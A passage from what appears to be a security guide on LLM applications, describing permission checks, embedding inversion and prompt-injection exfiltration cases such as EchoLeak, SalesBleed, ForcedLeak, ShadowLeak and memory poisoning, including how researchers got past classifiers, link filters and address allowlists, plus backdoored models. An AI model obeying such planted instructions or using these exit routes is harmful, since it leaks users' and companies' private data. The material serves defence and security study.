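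Row-level security cut leakage between tenants from 0.2 percent to zero over 1,000 queries, according to Liu and colleagues. If each version answered 1,000 queries, the difference is two leaks against none, which could easily be chance. Zero leaks in 1,000 queries is also compatible with a true rate of about 0.3 percent. The stronger reason to use row-level security is that the database engine applies the rule on every query.

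*Securing the Agent* reports a much higher baseline than 0.2 percent. Without a permission check, 98 to 100 percent of its deliberate attempts to cross the boundary between tenants leaked data, although the survey gives the figure as 80 percent. The system with the 0.2 percent baseline probably already had some form of filter, because the rate is so low. The two figures therefore don't describe the same risk.

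### When a model decides who may ask

Exact permission checks need accurate labels, and companies often change people's roles faster than they update their documents. In *ARBITER*, Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues (2025) tried having a language model check permissions instead. An administrator describes each role in plain language. The model compares the user's question with those descriptions before the search, and another check examines the reply. The system also adds the user's role to the search query, which favours passages suited to that role but doesn't exclude others.

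The test of ARBITER used 603 spell descriptions from the game *Dungeons & Dragons* because company documents are rarely available for research. Each spell was open to certain character classes, which stood in for job roles. The system should have refused 261 of the 389 test questions. The best version of ARBITER made the right decision 85 percent of the time. A conventional filter, which compared the user's role with each document's label, was right 91 percent of the time with the same model writing the answers.

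Those percentages give wrongful refusals and leaks equal weight. The published precision and recall imply that ARBITER let through about 24 of the 261 forbidden questions, compared with about 5 for the conventional filter. Both refused roughly a quarter of the legitimate questions.

The conventional filter made errors because the search sometimes missed the relevant spell or the model answered from what it already knew about the game, not because the label check failed. A model is unlikely to already know the shop's private contracts, so the conventional filter might leak even less there. Lorenzo and colleagues acknowledge that the gap could be a security weakness where the stakes are high. They did not measure the delay that several rounds of model checks would add.

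A model can still help without making the final decision. *Authorization Before Retrieval* supports using AI to draft and review access policies, as long as people remain responsible for what the policies are meant to do. The shop could have a model suggest labels for old files and a manager approve them.

### Conversations with several readers

In a shared channel, an assistant may search with one person's permissions and post the result where people without those permissions can read it. *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) gives the example of a finance chief's agent that reveals executives' pay to junior analysts.

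Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, propose that the model should receive a document only if everyone involved in the interaction may read it. For a set of participants U, the permitted passages are the intersection

P(U) = ⋂ P(u), for every u in U

In the kettle example, the clerk may read passages 3, 4 and 5, and a buyer may read 1, 3 and 5. If both are in the conversation, the assistant may use only 3 and 5. If a customer joins, the assistant may use only the manual.

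Bhatt and colleagues' rule also covers people who receive the output without using the assistant. In their example, an outsider, Bob, sends Alice an email containing a hidden instruction. When Alice asks her assistant to draft a reply, it looks up a project's revenue of $7 million and suggests meeting on 7 May. Alice sees an ordinary date and sends the reply, but Bob can infer the revenue from the date. A filter that searches replies for confidential figures would probably miss the leak too. The rule keeps the revenue document from reaching the model, because Bob has no permission to read it.

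This can be too restrictive for everyday work. A clerk replying to a customer may need internal guidance that customers can't open. Bhatt and colleagues would let Alice consent to the use of a restricted document when she reviews her assistant's drafts. She would then decide whether the document may be used, which is easier than judging whether a harmless-looking draft contains a hidden message. If the assistant sends messages without review, it must leave the document out.

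The paper applies the same principle to models that a company has trained further on its own files. A person may use such a model only if she may read every file used in that training. Everyone who wrote the paper works for Microsoft, which offers a version of this approach in its Copilot Tuning product. The company therefore has a commercial interest, but the basic rule is simple enough to check without relying on the product.

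A new member of a channel may be able to read replies that the assistant wrote before they joined, and an assistant with long-term memory may carry a fact from a private conversation into a group one. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) describes a system that checks the audience before stored items enter a shared assistant's context. It cites an earlier test in which a similar rule for a personal agent admitted no forbidden items in 79 invented scenarios. The test is evidence that the rule works as designed, but it can't measure how well a company keeps its membership lists up to date.

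### Broken permissions and overshared files

Every method so far assumes that the original permissions are right, but often they aren't. A manager at the shop might save a salary list in a folder that all staff can open, and it might sit there unnoticed for years. When a clerk asks the assistant about pay rises, the search finds the list, and the permission check passes because she is allowed to read it. Exposing a file through search when its permissions were always too wide is called oversharing.

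The shop can tell the two problems apart by having the clerk try to open the file directly. If she can, the file is overshared, and its owner needs to restrict it. If she can't, the search has lost the file's permissions or failed to apply them, and the developers need to fix the software. Moving the check earlier would help only with the second problem.

Bhatt and colleagues cite a November 2024 news report that Microsoft customers had found Copilot could let them read personnel documents and chief executives' emails. Either problem could produce that result. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that access lists can be wrong and say that companies must find and correct the errors, so the paper's guarantee of confidentiality depends on companies doing so.

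Confidentiality labels are a separate control from access-control lists (ACLs). A company may allow an employee to read an email but forbid its AI assistant to process it. In 2026, Microsoft's Copilot had a fault involving emails labelled confidential. An ACL check can't detect that an assistant has processed an email against its label, because the person asking may be entitled to open the email.

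### Recovering text from embeddings

Someone who steals the index may not need the assistant to recover text from it. Embeddings are numbers, but they retain enough information for an attacker to reconstruct some of the original wording. In embedding inversion, the attacker runs a decoder, a model trained to turn embeddings back into text. Vec2Text is one decoder that researchers use for this.

Liu and colleagues describe a defence by Ye and colleagues that encrypts embeddings while preserving the distances between them, so the software can still search them. The defence reduced the similarity between reconstructed and original text from 83 to 12 on BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on matching word sequences. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that such protections often make a system slower or its results less useful.

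Deleting an embedding doesn't always remove the risk. Many databases first mark an embedding as deleted and erase it later. Chakraborttii and colleagues, also cited in Liu's survey, found that such embeddings could remain in the index and be inverted until someone rebuilt the index. Changing the encryption keys reduced recovery from 0.207 to zero on ROUGE-L, a text-overlap score with a maximum of 1. On clinical notes, the attack scored only 0.009 even without a defence, mostly because the decoder handled medical language badly. A better decoder might recover more.

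The shop should therefore protect its index as carefully as the original documents. Encrypting the embeddings does not stop a clerk from asking the assistant about files the clerk may not read, because the software still gives the model readable passages.

### Facts without the original words

Some companies want an assistant to use a document without reproducing it. A common safeguard searches each reply for text copied from the source. Liu and colleagues tested how well this protects documents in experiments published in October 2026. They used 192 documents from Wikipedia and scientific papers, with three undisclosed facts for each. The safeguard removed any run of eight words that matched a protected document.

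A simulated attacker could send three queries, adjusting each one after seeing the previous reply. Without the filter, Qwen3-8B visibly copied a passage of at least 20 tokens in 55 percent of cases. With the filter, it never did, but the attacker still recovered 48.3 percent of the hidden facts, compared with 60 percent without it. For example, if a contract says that Harwick credits £9 for each cracked kettle, the model can state this in words that the filter doesn't recognise.

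The attacker recovered 3.3 percent of the facts after one query, 5 percent after two and 48.3 percent after three, so a test that stopped after one query would have made the safeguard look almost perfect. Only 11 of the 118 papers surveyed gave the attacker several queries and let each depend on earlier replies.

The result comes from 40 test items and has a 95 percent confidence interval of 36.7 to 60.8 percent. Recovery was 62.7 percent for Wikipedia and 24.4 percent for scientific papers, which suggests that the model may have already known some of the Wikipedia facts. But in another test, without the safeguard, recovery was 43.3 percentage points higher when the document was present than when it was absent, so prior knowledge is unlikely to explain most of the leakage.

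Human judgements were less consistent. In a separate sample of 18 replies per condition, the safeguard reduced the rate of substantial recovery from 66.7 to 38.9 percent for Phi-4-14B. For Qwen3-8B, the model behind the 48.3 percent figure, the rate fell from 33.3 percent to zero. The samples are small, and a reply that doesn't count as substantial recovery can still reveal an important fact.

A permission filter that removed documents the user may not access before the model read anything reduced the three-query result for Qwen3-8B from 48.3 to 22.5 percent. The model can still disclose facts from the documents it is allowed to use. To keep Harwick's £9 credit from its clerks, the shop has to keep the contract out of the context window.

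## How can an outsider's text make an application send private data away?

When one of the shop's buyers who has permission to read the Harwick contract asks the assistant about it, every permission check passes and the contract enters the context window. If a stranger's email enters the same context window, the model may follow instructions in the email and send the contract's terms to the stranger. The stranger needs no account with the shop, and the buyer doesn't have to make a mistake.

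### Three conditions for exfiltration

Exfiltration means moving data out of a system to someone who is not entitled to it. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three properties that together let an attacker do this through an agent:

1. The agent has access to private data.
2. It reads untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could control.
3. It can communicate outward in a way that could carry the data.

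Suppose the shop's assistant also sends email for support clerks. A stranger files a ticket with hidden instructions telling the assistant to look up recent orders and email him the customers' addresses. Removing any one of the three properties would stop this attack, but it would also make the assistant less useful.

| Property removed | Why the theft fails | What the shop loses |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | The assistant can read only public pages, so it has nothing to send | It cannot say where a parcel is or check a refund |
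| Untrusted content | The assistant reads only text that staff wrote, so the instructions never reach the model | It cannot read tickets |
| Outward communication | The model may look up the orders, but the addresses stay inside the shop | It cannot email customers or show links and outside images |

The first two removals take away most of the reason for having a support assistant. Blocking the ways data can leave keeps more of the assistant's usefulness, and vendors usually choose to do that. Willison lists 14 cases between April 2023 and February 2025, in products including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Grok. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually this way.

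A vendor can do this only for its own product. Users who connect tools from several vendors through MCP can bring the three properties together without noticing. A single tool can also have all three. GitHub's MCP server could read public bug reports, which anyone may file, read private code, and publish text in a pull request (a proposed change to a project).

An attacker who is chatting with the application can read its replies, so blocking the other ways data can leave doesn't help. The shop has to limit the data the application can retrieve, for example with the ownership check on orders. A ticket that can't extract data may still prompt a refund.

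### Ways out of an application

Willison describes the possible exits as almost limitless. The main ones work as follows.

| Exit | Why it carries data | Does a person have to act? |
|---|---|---|
| Image in a reply | The browser requests the image's web address, which can contain data | No |
| Link in a reply | The browser sends the address when the reader clicks | Usually |
| Domain-name lookup | The name passes to a server that the domain's owner controls | No |
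| Email or chat message | The recipient reads it | Only if the application asks for approval |
| Write to a shared place | Outsiders can already read that place | Only if the application asks for approval |
| Other tool call | The arguments travel to whoever runs the service | Only if the application asks for approval |

Images are convenient for attackers because models often format replies in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and pictures. Markdown identifies an image by its web address, and many chat programs request that address as soon as they display the reply. Hostile instructions can make the model add a customer's name to the end of the address. The attacker's server records the full address when it receives the request, so it doesn't need to return a picture.

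A link can send data out the same way, but only if the user clicks it. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, reported in February 2024, that an attacker could exploit with a phishing email. The email led Copilot to search the user's inbox and put what it found in a link as invisible characters. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. Amazon dealt with a similar problem in Amazon Q for Business by no longer displaying links.

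Data can also leave through domain-name lookups, which are a less obvious route. Before a computer can contact a website, it looks up the site's numerical address in the Domain Name System (DNS). The lookup eventually reaches a name server that the domain's owner runs, so the owner sees any text placed in front of the domain name. Each part of a name can hold up to 63 characters, enough for a customer's name and postcode. The data leaves before the computer requests any page, so a rule that blocks only the page request doesn't stop the leak.

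An application can expose private data without contacting the attacker, by writing to a place that others can read. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* (2026) reports demonstrations that the security company Zenity gave in August 2026. In one, hostile text led the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser to make a user's private GitHub repositories public, so anyone, including an attacker, could read the code. In another, Anthropic's browser extension sent phishing emails without the user's knowledge.

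Attackers can also use an agent's ordinary tools to send data out. ShadowLeak, an attack that researchers reported to OpenAI in June 2025, used ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which could read Gmail and browse the web. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an email contained hidden instructions for the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address that included data from them. The request came from OpenAI's servers, where the agent ran, so it might never have appeared in the records of the user's browser or employer. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, and nobody has linked it to a campaign against real victims.

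### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using an employee's emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim found that a stranger could take data from it by sending one email. They reported the flaw privately, and it became public on 11 June as EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711 in the standard catalogue of software vulnerabilities). In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack from published material.

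Aim's researchers got their email past Microsoft's classifier, which looked for injected instructions in incoming text, by phrasing the instructions as an ordinary request to the human recipient. Copilot also had to retrieve the email when the employee asked about something else. A passage about taking leave is likely to match a question about leave, whoever wrote it, so the researchers filled the email with passages on this and other subjects that employees often ask about, and repeated the instructions beside each one (Willison, 2025).

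When the employee asked Copilot a question, the email entered the context window along with internal material. The email's instructions told the model to pick out the most sensitive information there. Aim Security's *EchoLeak* states that the attack could reach anything in Copilot's context window, including the chat history and the documents it had fetched. The employee was entitled to read all of it, so checking her permissions would have found nothing wrong.

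The data then had to get past two more safeguards. Copilot removed ordinary outside links from its replies, but its filter missed Markdown links that put the address at the end of the text. The researchers used this form for an image so that nobody had to click. The browser's Content Security Policy, a list of sites from which a page may load material, would have blocked the attackers' server, but the list included a Microsoft Teams service that fetched other web addresses on request. The image pointed to that service, which passed the request and the stolen data on to the attackers. The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

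Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that customers did not need to do anything. Microsoft told Aim that the flaw had affected no customers. Reddy and Gujral add that Copilot now strips this kind of link and embedded images from outside content. Companies can also configure Copilot to ignore external email, which keeps out an attacker's message but prevents employees from asking about messages from customers or suppliers.

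Microsoft scored EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both describe a flaw that an attacker could exploit over a network without an account or any action by the user. The only known theft was the researchers' own demonstration. The Copilot flaw of February 2024 had already combined a hostile email with a search of the inbox, though EchoLeak removed the need for a click. Reddy and Gujral therefore overstate its novelty when they call it the first known case of someone using prompt injection to take data from a production system.

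Aim's Gruss told Fortune (2025) that Microsoft had tried and failed to block the attack at several points, and that a lasting solution would require a fundamental redesign. Aim sells protection for AI agents, so it benefits from the conclusion that a redesign is needed. The sequence of events does support the claim about failed blocks, because the researchers got past a classifier, a link filter and a browser rule, each of which addressed one step of the attack. Ravia (2025) warned in the original disclosure, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, that other chatbots and agents using document search might have the same weakness.

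### SalesBleed in Salesforce Agentforce

Fifteen months later, on 24 September, Zenity disclosed a similar attack, which it named SalesBleed, on Agentforce, the platform on which Salesforce's customers run agents. These agents work with customer relationship management (CRM) records, where companies keep contacts and sales. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes the attack.

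Many companies put a Salesforce form called Web-to-Lead on their public websites so that potential customers can leave their details. Each submission becomes a CRM record. An attacker can hide instructions in a submission without logging in.

An agent later reads the record as part of its normal work and treats the hidden text as instructions. It then uses its search tool to fetch other records. In Zenity's test, the instructions were to fetch company names and deal sizes, but an attacker could have requested anything the tool could reach.

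Salesforce's Trusted URLs control removes unapproved web addresses from an agent's output. Zenity got data past this control by sending it through domain-name lookups, which required no click from the victim.

Zenity reported the flaws in June, and by 18 August Salesforce had fully closed the gap in Trusted URLs, which stopped the attack. Poireault reports no real victims. The fix only blocked the route by which data left, and Zenity warned that the same three conditions for an attack exist in any agent that reads outsiders' records, displays links or images, and can search private data.

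An earlier attack on Agentforce, called ForcedLeak, supports the warning. Noma Labs carried it out in 2025 using the same web form. Information Security Buzz explains that Salesforce's list of trusted addresses still contained a domain whose registration had expired. An attacker who controlled that domain could use image requests to receive CRM data. Salesforce tightened its rules for trusted addresses by 8 September 2025. Ravia, the head of Aim's research group, told The Hacker News (2025) that ForcedLeak was a variant of EchoLeak.

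In April 2026, Capsule Security used public forms to extract data from Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents. Both vendors issued patches, according to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026). Within about a year, three research teams had taken data from Agentforce by submitting text through public forms. The shop's contact form gives an attacker the same kind of entry because it turns a stranger's message into a ticket.

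### How general is the pattern?

In July 2026, four teams published research on AI agent security within about ten days. The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) argues that they all found the same security flaw, which lies in what surrounds the model. Willison's conditions allow a stricter test, and some of the four findings fit them better than others.

Manifold Security examined Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. The extension has nine built-in tasks, some of which read the user's Gmail, documents or calendar, and it starts a task when the user clicks. It did not check whether the click was genuine, so another browser extension could forge it. The attacker needs an extension that can already run a script on claude.ai, and in the default mode the user still has to approve the task (The Hacker News, 2026). The flaw's severity score was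 7.7 out of 10 by default and 9.6 with approval turned off, according to TechRadar.

Anthropic had already limited outside extensions to these fixed tasks in May, after an earlier flaw. Manifold reported that the forged click still worked on 7 July. This attack doesn't require any hostile text to reach the model. The fault is in authentication, because the software accepts another program's click as the user's. Training the model to resist injected instructions would not fix it.

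Semgrep, which makes tools for finding flaws in code, altered an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, so that it wrote code with a hidden security hole. This took about an hour's work, less than £75 and ten poisoned training examples. It is a serious problem for people who use such models, but the experiment did not involve private data or any way to send it out of an application.

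David Kaplan of the security firm Origin modified a model so that it stole data through an email tool. This is a problem for Willison's second condition, because the hostile instruction was in the model's weights, the numbers set during training. A shop that let such a model read only text written by its own staff could still have its customers' addresses stolen.

PromptArmor's study measured how quickly the three conditions can change by tracking 2,517 connectors, which link ChatGPT and Claude to services such as Gmail and Slack. Within six weeks, 931 had changed. Suppliers added 1,686 tools to connectors already in use. Dropbox's connector grew from 8 tools to 24, four of which could destroy data. A company might approve a connector that only reads files and find a month later that it can also share them.

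In the remaining study, emails planted false memories. The attack involved private data and an outsider's text, but The Next Web does not report any data theft. None of the four studies therefore demonstrates the whole sequence of entry, access and exit, except for Kaplan's separate model, which had an unusual entry.

Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes PromptArmor's 2025 demonstration against Antigravity, Google's programming tool. Hidden text in an online guide led the agent to collect passwords and code from the user's workspace and send them out by visiting a malicious website. Adversa AI's *Top Agentic AI security resources* (2026), a list compiled by a security company, includes a July attack in which Claude revealed stored personal details one letter at a time by following links arranged alphabetically.

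That last method works without putting private data in the web address. If a page offers 26 links, one for each letter, whoever runs the server can tell from each request which letter the model chose. An eight-letter surname takes eight requests. A filter that searches addresses for private data would find only ordinary links.

This pattern is common to products from Microsoft, Salesforce, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, although it doesn't explain every attack on an agent. All these thefts were demonstrations by researchers, so they show that the route exists but give little indication of how often criminals use it. Vendors disagreed about what needed repair. Google fixed everything Zenity reported in its August demonstrations, while the other browser makers said they couldn't reproduce some flaws, had seen them before or didn't consider them worth fixing.

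### Instructions saved in memory

If an agent has long-term memory, the theft can take place over more than one session. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes an office assistant that processes each incoming email and saves a summary, a few facts, a record of useful steps or the full text, depending on its design. When the user later sets a task, the software retrieves relevant entries and adds them to the context window, so the assistant can use the information that, for example, a colleague moved a deadline.

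Suppose the shop's assistant keeps notes on suppliers:

1. On Monday a stranger who claims to work for Harwick emails the shop. He writes that all claims for damaged kettles now need a copy sent to a second address.
2. The assistant saves the address as a fact about Harwick, and the session ends.
3. On Thursday a clerk asks the assistant to submit a claim for three cracked kettles. The software retrieves the note, and the assistant copies the claim, including three customers' names and addresses, to the stranger.

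Monday's session uses no customer data and sends nothing out, and Thursday's session reads no outside message, so the shop would find neither dangerous if it tested each one separately against Willison's conditions. But the stranger's text passed from Monday's session to Thursday's in a note that looks like the assistant's own.

Putting such an entry into an agent's memory is called memory poisoning. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) identifies four channels through which attackers can write to memory, and finds that the attacks persist because agents retrieve old entries without verifying their origin. Its attacks on two agents succeeded 50.46 percent of the time on average. Existing defences against prompt injection did not solve the problem, perhaps because the entry may not look like an attack when the model reads it again.

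In the July email study, agents saved the attacker's instructions in more than half of cases without warning the user, after the messages had passed normal spam filters. That result covers only the first step of the attack. To steal data, the attacker also needs a later task that retrieves the saved entry and an agent that can send data out.

The entry lasts longer if the user doesn't notice it. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) studies emails that look like routine updates and are designed to produce a visible reply that mentions neither the new memory nor its source. A clerk who read only the assistant's replies would have no reason to look for the entry. Adversa AI also lists an attack that changes an agent's remembered reasoning instead of its facts, using language that keyword filters miss.

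The shop could have a clerk approve each new memory, but labelling each one with its origin is more reliable, because a false contact address looks as ordinary as a real one. When the software retrieves Monday's note on Thursday, it would treat the new session as containing a stranger's text and withhold the tool that sends customer data out. Every summary and copy must keep the label, because a single unlabelled version would make the attack possible again.

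### Stopping automatic fetching

The simplest fix is to stop the shop's website from loading images from addresses that the model writes. If customers need pictures, the model can supply a product number and the shop's software can insert the matching photograph from its own catalogue, so no image request goes to an outsider.

Removing images blocks the route EchoLeak used to send data out without a click, but a link can still send data if somebody clicks it. Removing links as well, as Amazon did, means customers can't follow a parcel-tracking link from the chat. Neither change stops a tool from sending data by email or by visiting a website, because those requests don't depend on how the browser displays a reply. A reply without images can also leak data if another program handles it. Adversa AI lists a July demonstration in which Apple's Terminal program interpreted formatting codes in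 an agent's output and sent data through a domain-name lookup.

### Limiting destinations

A list of approved destinations allows more ordinary work. The earlier cases show several ways in which such a list can fail:

- An approved service forwards requests to other addresses, as the Teams service did in EchoLeak.
- An approved domain expires and passes to someone else, as in ForcedLeak.
- The data leaves in a domain-name lookup that the address filter does not stop, as in SalesBleed.
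- The request starts on a different machine from the one that enforces the list, as it would have in ShadowLeak.

Reddy and Gujral recommend refusing all destinations by default, following redirects to their end before approving an address, and sending permitted requests through the company's own relay. The shop has to apply this limit on the server that runs the assistant's tools as well as in customers' browsers. That server should also refuse to look up domain names that aren't on the list of permitted destinations, because the lookup itself can carry the data out before the relay blocks the page.

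A check for malicious addresses needs to examine the outgoing request, which contains the final address. Zenity had difficulty making Gemini in Chrome visit a malicious site until the researchers split the address into pieces and had the model reassemble them. A filter that looked for the whole address in the incoming text would have missed it.

A list of approved domains is sometimes too broad to prevent leaks. The shop's programmers may need GitHub, where private and public repositories share a domain, so software has to check which repository the assistant is writing to and who can read it. An approved email recipient can also be a risk, because the customer who wrote a ticket may be the attacker, so the shop has to limit which records the assistant can look up for that ticket.

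### Separating sessions

The shop can keep outsiders' text and private data apart instead of blocking the ways data can leave. One session can read a stranger's email without access to internal files, and a separate session that doesn't see the email can answer questions from those files. Reddy and Gujral suggest that assistants use internal sources by default and include external ones only when the user asks for them.

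The paper argues that EchoLeak would fail by design under this rule, but its own table of defences marks the same measure as failing against the final theft. It also refers to tests, yet it reports no experiments and elsewhere describes the comparison as theoretical. The reasoning behind the separation is sound, since a model cannot follow instructions in an email it never receives, but the paper doesn't measure how well the separation would work in Copilot.

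Its main weakness is that it can be hard to decide what counts as internal. The shop's old tickets are in its own database, but customers wrote them. An employee may have pasted a supplier's email into a staff guide, or an attacker may have taken over an employee's account. Shared memory can also reconnect sessions that the developers meant to keep separate. The software therefore has to track where text came from rather than rely on where the shop stores it.

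Keeping the two kinds of material apart is most limiting for work that needs both. A buyer who wants to check whether Harwick's latest email agrees with its contract has to put them in the same session. The shop could allow this but turn off email, web access and outside images until the session ends. The buyer would get her answer on the screen and have to write to Harwick herself.

With support tickets, the connection between sessions can be narrower. The session that reads the ticket could pass on only an order number and one of ten complaint types, and the next session could look up the order without seeing the customer's words. An attacker could still get the wrong number or type passed on, so the ownership check would still be needed. The assistant would also lose any detail that didn't fit the form, such as a customer's remark that she would be away on the delivery date.

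## How does model output become an attack on the software that uses it?

Passing only an order number from one session to the next protects the shop if the receiving program treats whatever arrives as an order number. Many programs don't restrict their input this way. A database may run the model's text as a command, a browser may run it as part of a page, and a server may treat it as a web address and fetch it. Security engineers use the term "sink" for a component where data takes effect, such as a database or a browser page.

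In the attacks in this section, outside text influences the model's output, and the software that receives that output (the sink) uses it without checking that it is safe. The flaw is in the sink and is usually of a long-known kind. OWASP calls the general weakness improper output handling. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) matches it to two long-standing entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software flaws: failing to neutralise special characters in output, and rebuilding program objects from untrusted data.

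Published flaws fit this account. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined 295 GitHub security advisories for packages related to language models. Injection flaws were the largest group, including 24 cases of code injection and 22 of command injection. The study found no implementation weakness specific to LLMs. This result partly reflects the catalogue used to classify the weaknesses, which MITRE built for conventional software, although it now has an entry for prompt injection.

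Advisories also don't cover every flaw. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* describes a flaw that a researcher named Guan reported to Anthropic in October 2025. Anthropic rated the flaw's severity at 9.4 out of 10, paid $100 and updated its documentation, but published no advisory.

### Databases

Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by keeping a customer's words separate from the database command, but this works only if a programmer wrote the command. If the model writes it, the customer can influence the whole command, so there is no fixed part to protect.

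Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023), in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, tested whether users could attack a database through a chatbot on a small job-advertising site. The chatbot used LangChain and GPT-3.5 to turn questions into SQL, and its database account could read and change every table. With LangChain's standard instructions, users could delete a table, change someone's telephone number or list all users just by asking the chatbot.

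The researchers then told the model never to change data and never to show one user's records to another. These rules stopped the simplest requests, but a message that imitated the record of an earlier, successful deletion bypassed the ban on changes, and a user who claimed to be somebody else bypassed the privacy rule. Both attacks worked in all 30 repetitions.

Attackers could also put hostile text in a job advertisement and wait for another user to ask about vacancies. One advertisement made the chatbot answer that there were no jobs. This attack worked every time on a version limited to one query per question and in 60 percent of attempts on a version that could run several. On the second version, another advertisement made the chatbot change a user's email address, which could let the attacker take over the account, and then answer the original question as usual.

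Pedro and colleagues tried the attacks on six other models and reproduced most of them wherever the model could run the chatbot reliably. GPT-4 was the hardest to manipulate. These models date from 2023, and newer ones resist better. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried similar techniques on newer models in 2026, and none worked. Their application fetched web addresses instead of writing SQL, so this was not a repeat of the original experiment.

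The defences have aged better than the attacks. Pedro and colleagues added a chatbot to an existing bookshop application and tested four:

- A read-only database account stopped every attack that changed data, but not those that read other users' records.
- Query rewriting limited each sensitive table to the logged-in user's rows before the model's query ran. It stopped the unauthorised reads and took about 2 milliseconds.
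- Loading the user's own data into the prompt in advance also stopped the unauthorised reads, but a long record makes each request slower and more expensive.
- A second model inspected query results for hostile text. It caught both planted messages, but an attacker may be able to manipulate it too.

Neither database control stopped the false answer about vacancies, because the chatbot ran a legitimate query and changed no data.

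### Two designs for the shop's order database

Suppose the shop's developers are choosing between two designs. In one, the model writes any SQL it likes and the software runs it under an administrator account. In the other, the developers write the query and the model fills in a value:

```
SELECT status, delivery_date
FROM orders
WHERE order_id = ? AND customer_id = ?
```

The model supplies the order number, the web server takes the customer's identity from her login, and the query runs under a database account that can only read the order table.

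| What the assistant receives | Free SQL, administrator account | Fixed query, read-only account |
|---|---|---|
| A customer asks where her own order is | Answers | Answers |
| A ticket contains an instruction to delete all orders | May delete them | Cannot delete anything |
| Someone asks for every customer's address | May list them | Has no query that returns addresses |
| A customer gives a stranger's order number | May return the order | Finds no matching order |
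| A manager asks which month had the most cracked kettles | Probably answers | Cannot answer without a new query |

Where the middle column uses "may", the outcome depends on the model. The attacks in the right-hand column fail whatever the model outputs, because its output cannot add a deletion to the query or give the account permission to delete anything.

The fixed query and the read-only account protect against different mistakes. The account can't delete an order even if a programmer later adds a tool that accepts arbitrary SQL, and the fixed query can't use any extra permissions that somebody gives the account. The customer's identity in the last line is still needed to stop a customer from looking up a stranger's parcel, as in the order-lookup flaw.

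The safer design limits staff who analyse sales, because they may need to ask questions that no developer anticipated, like the manager's. For them, the shop could let the model write SQL under a read-only account on a separate copy of the database without names or addresses. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also recommend parsing the model's query and rejecting it if it uses a forbidden operation or table.

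### Web pages

A web page can contain small programs, usually in JavaScript, that run in the reader's browser. In cross-site scripting (XSS), an attacker inserts such a program into a page that somebody else opens. The browser can't distinguish this program from the site's own code, so the program runs with the reader's login.

In the shop, a hostile ticket could lead the model to include code in its summary of the complaint. The shop saves the summary, and a support clerk later opens it. If the page inserts the summary without sanitising it, the code runs in her browser and can do whatever she can do on the shop's site, including approving refunds.

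Code can also be hidden in encoded text until the model decodes it. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a 2024 demonstration against DeepSeek's chat website, in which Johann Rehberger asked the model to decode a piece of text. The reply contained web code that the page ran and that could read the user's login token. A filter that searched incoming messages for web code would have found only a string of letters and digits.

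Rehberger typed the request himself. An attacker would have to get the text into the victim's chat, perhaps through a document the victim asks the model to summarise. Securing's *New, old and new-old web vulnerabilities in the Era of LLMs* collects bug reports from open-source LLM applications, including some of cross-site scripting.

The fix is the same as for a customer's product review. The software encodes the characters that begin web code, so the browser displays them as text. If the shop wants bold type and lists in its replies, it can use a sanitiser, a program that allows only a short list of harmless formatting and removes everything else. Either step has to happen just before display, after the model has finished decoding or rewriting the text.

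Cross-site request forgery, another old web flaw, can affect what the model reads later. A malicious page makes a visitor's browser send a request to a site where the visitor is already logged in. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian outline a case in which the request writes a false payment address into an assistant's memory, which the assistant might use weeks later. The model doesn't have to receive any hostile text during the forgery, so a prompt filter would not detect the attack. The usual fix is to require an unpredictable token in each request, which the malicious page can't supply.

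### Templates and structured documents

Shops usually produce emails from templates. A developer writes the message with a placeholder for the customer's name, and a program called a template engine fills it in. Many engines also evaluate expressions, for example to add up a bill. In server-side template injection, outside text becomes part of the template, and the engine evaluates any expressions that text contains. On some engines this lets an attacker run commands on the server.

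An LLM application has a template injection flaw if it passes the model's reply to a template engine as a template. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian cite an application that did so with Jinja2, a widely used Python engine. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* lists a similar flaw in spacy-llm, a package for using language models in text processing. That flaw allowed an attacker to run arbitrary code.

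The developer can fix this template injection flaw by writing the template and passing the model's reply as a value for one placeholder. The engine then copies the reply into the email without evaluating it. Instructing the model not to produce template expressions is a much weaker defence, since a customer may have a legitimate reason to ask about them and an attacker can disguise them.

XML, a format that many older business systems use to exchange records, has a comparable problem. An XML document can define a name that stands for the contents of a file, and a badly configured parser will open that file and insert its text. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe how a model that prepares XML for an old system could pass on such a definition, though they constructed the example by analogy and did not test it. Turning off external references in the parser removes the problem, whether a person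 or a model wrote the document.

### Operating-system commands and MCP servers

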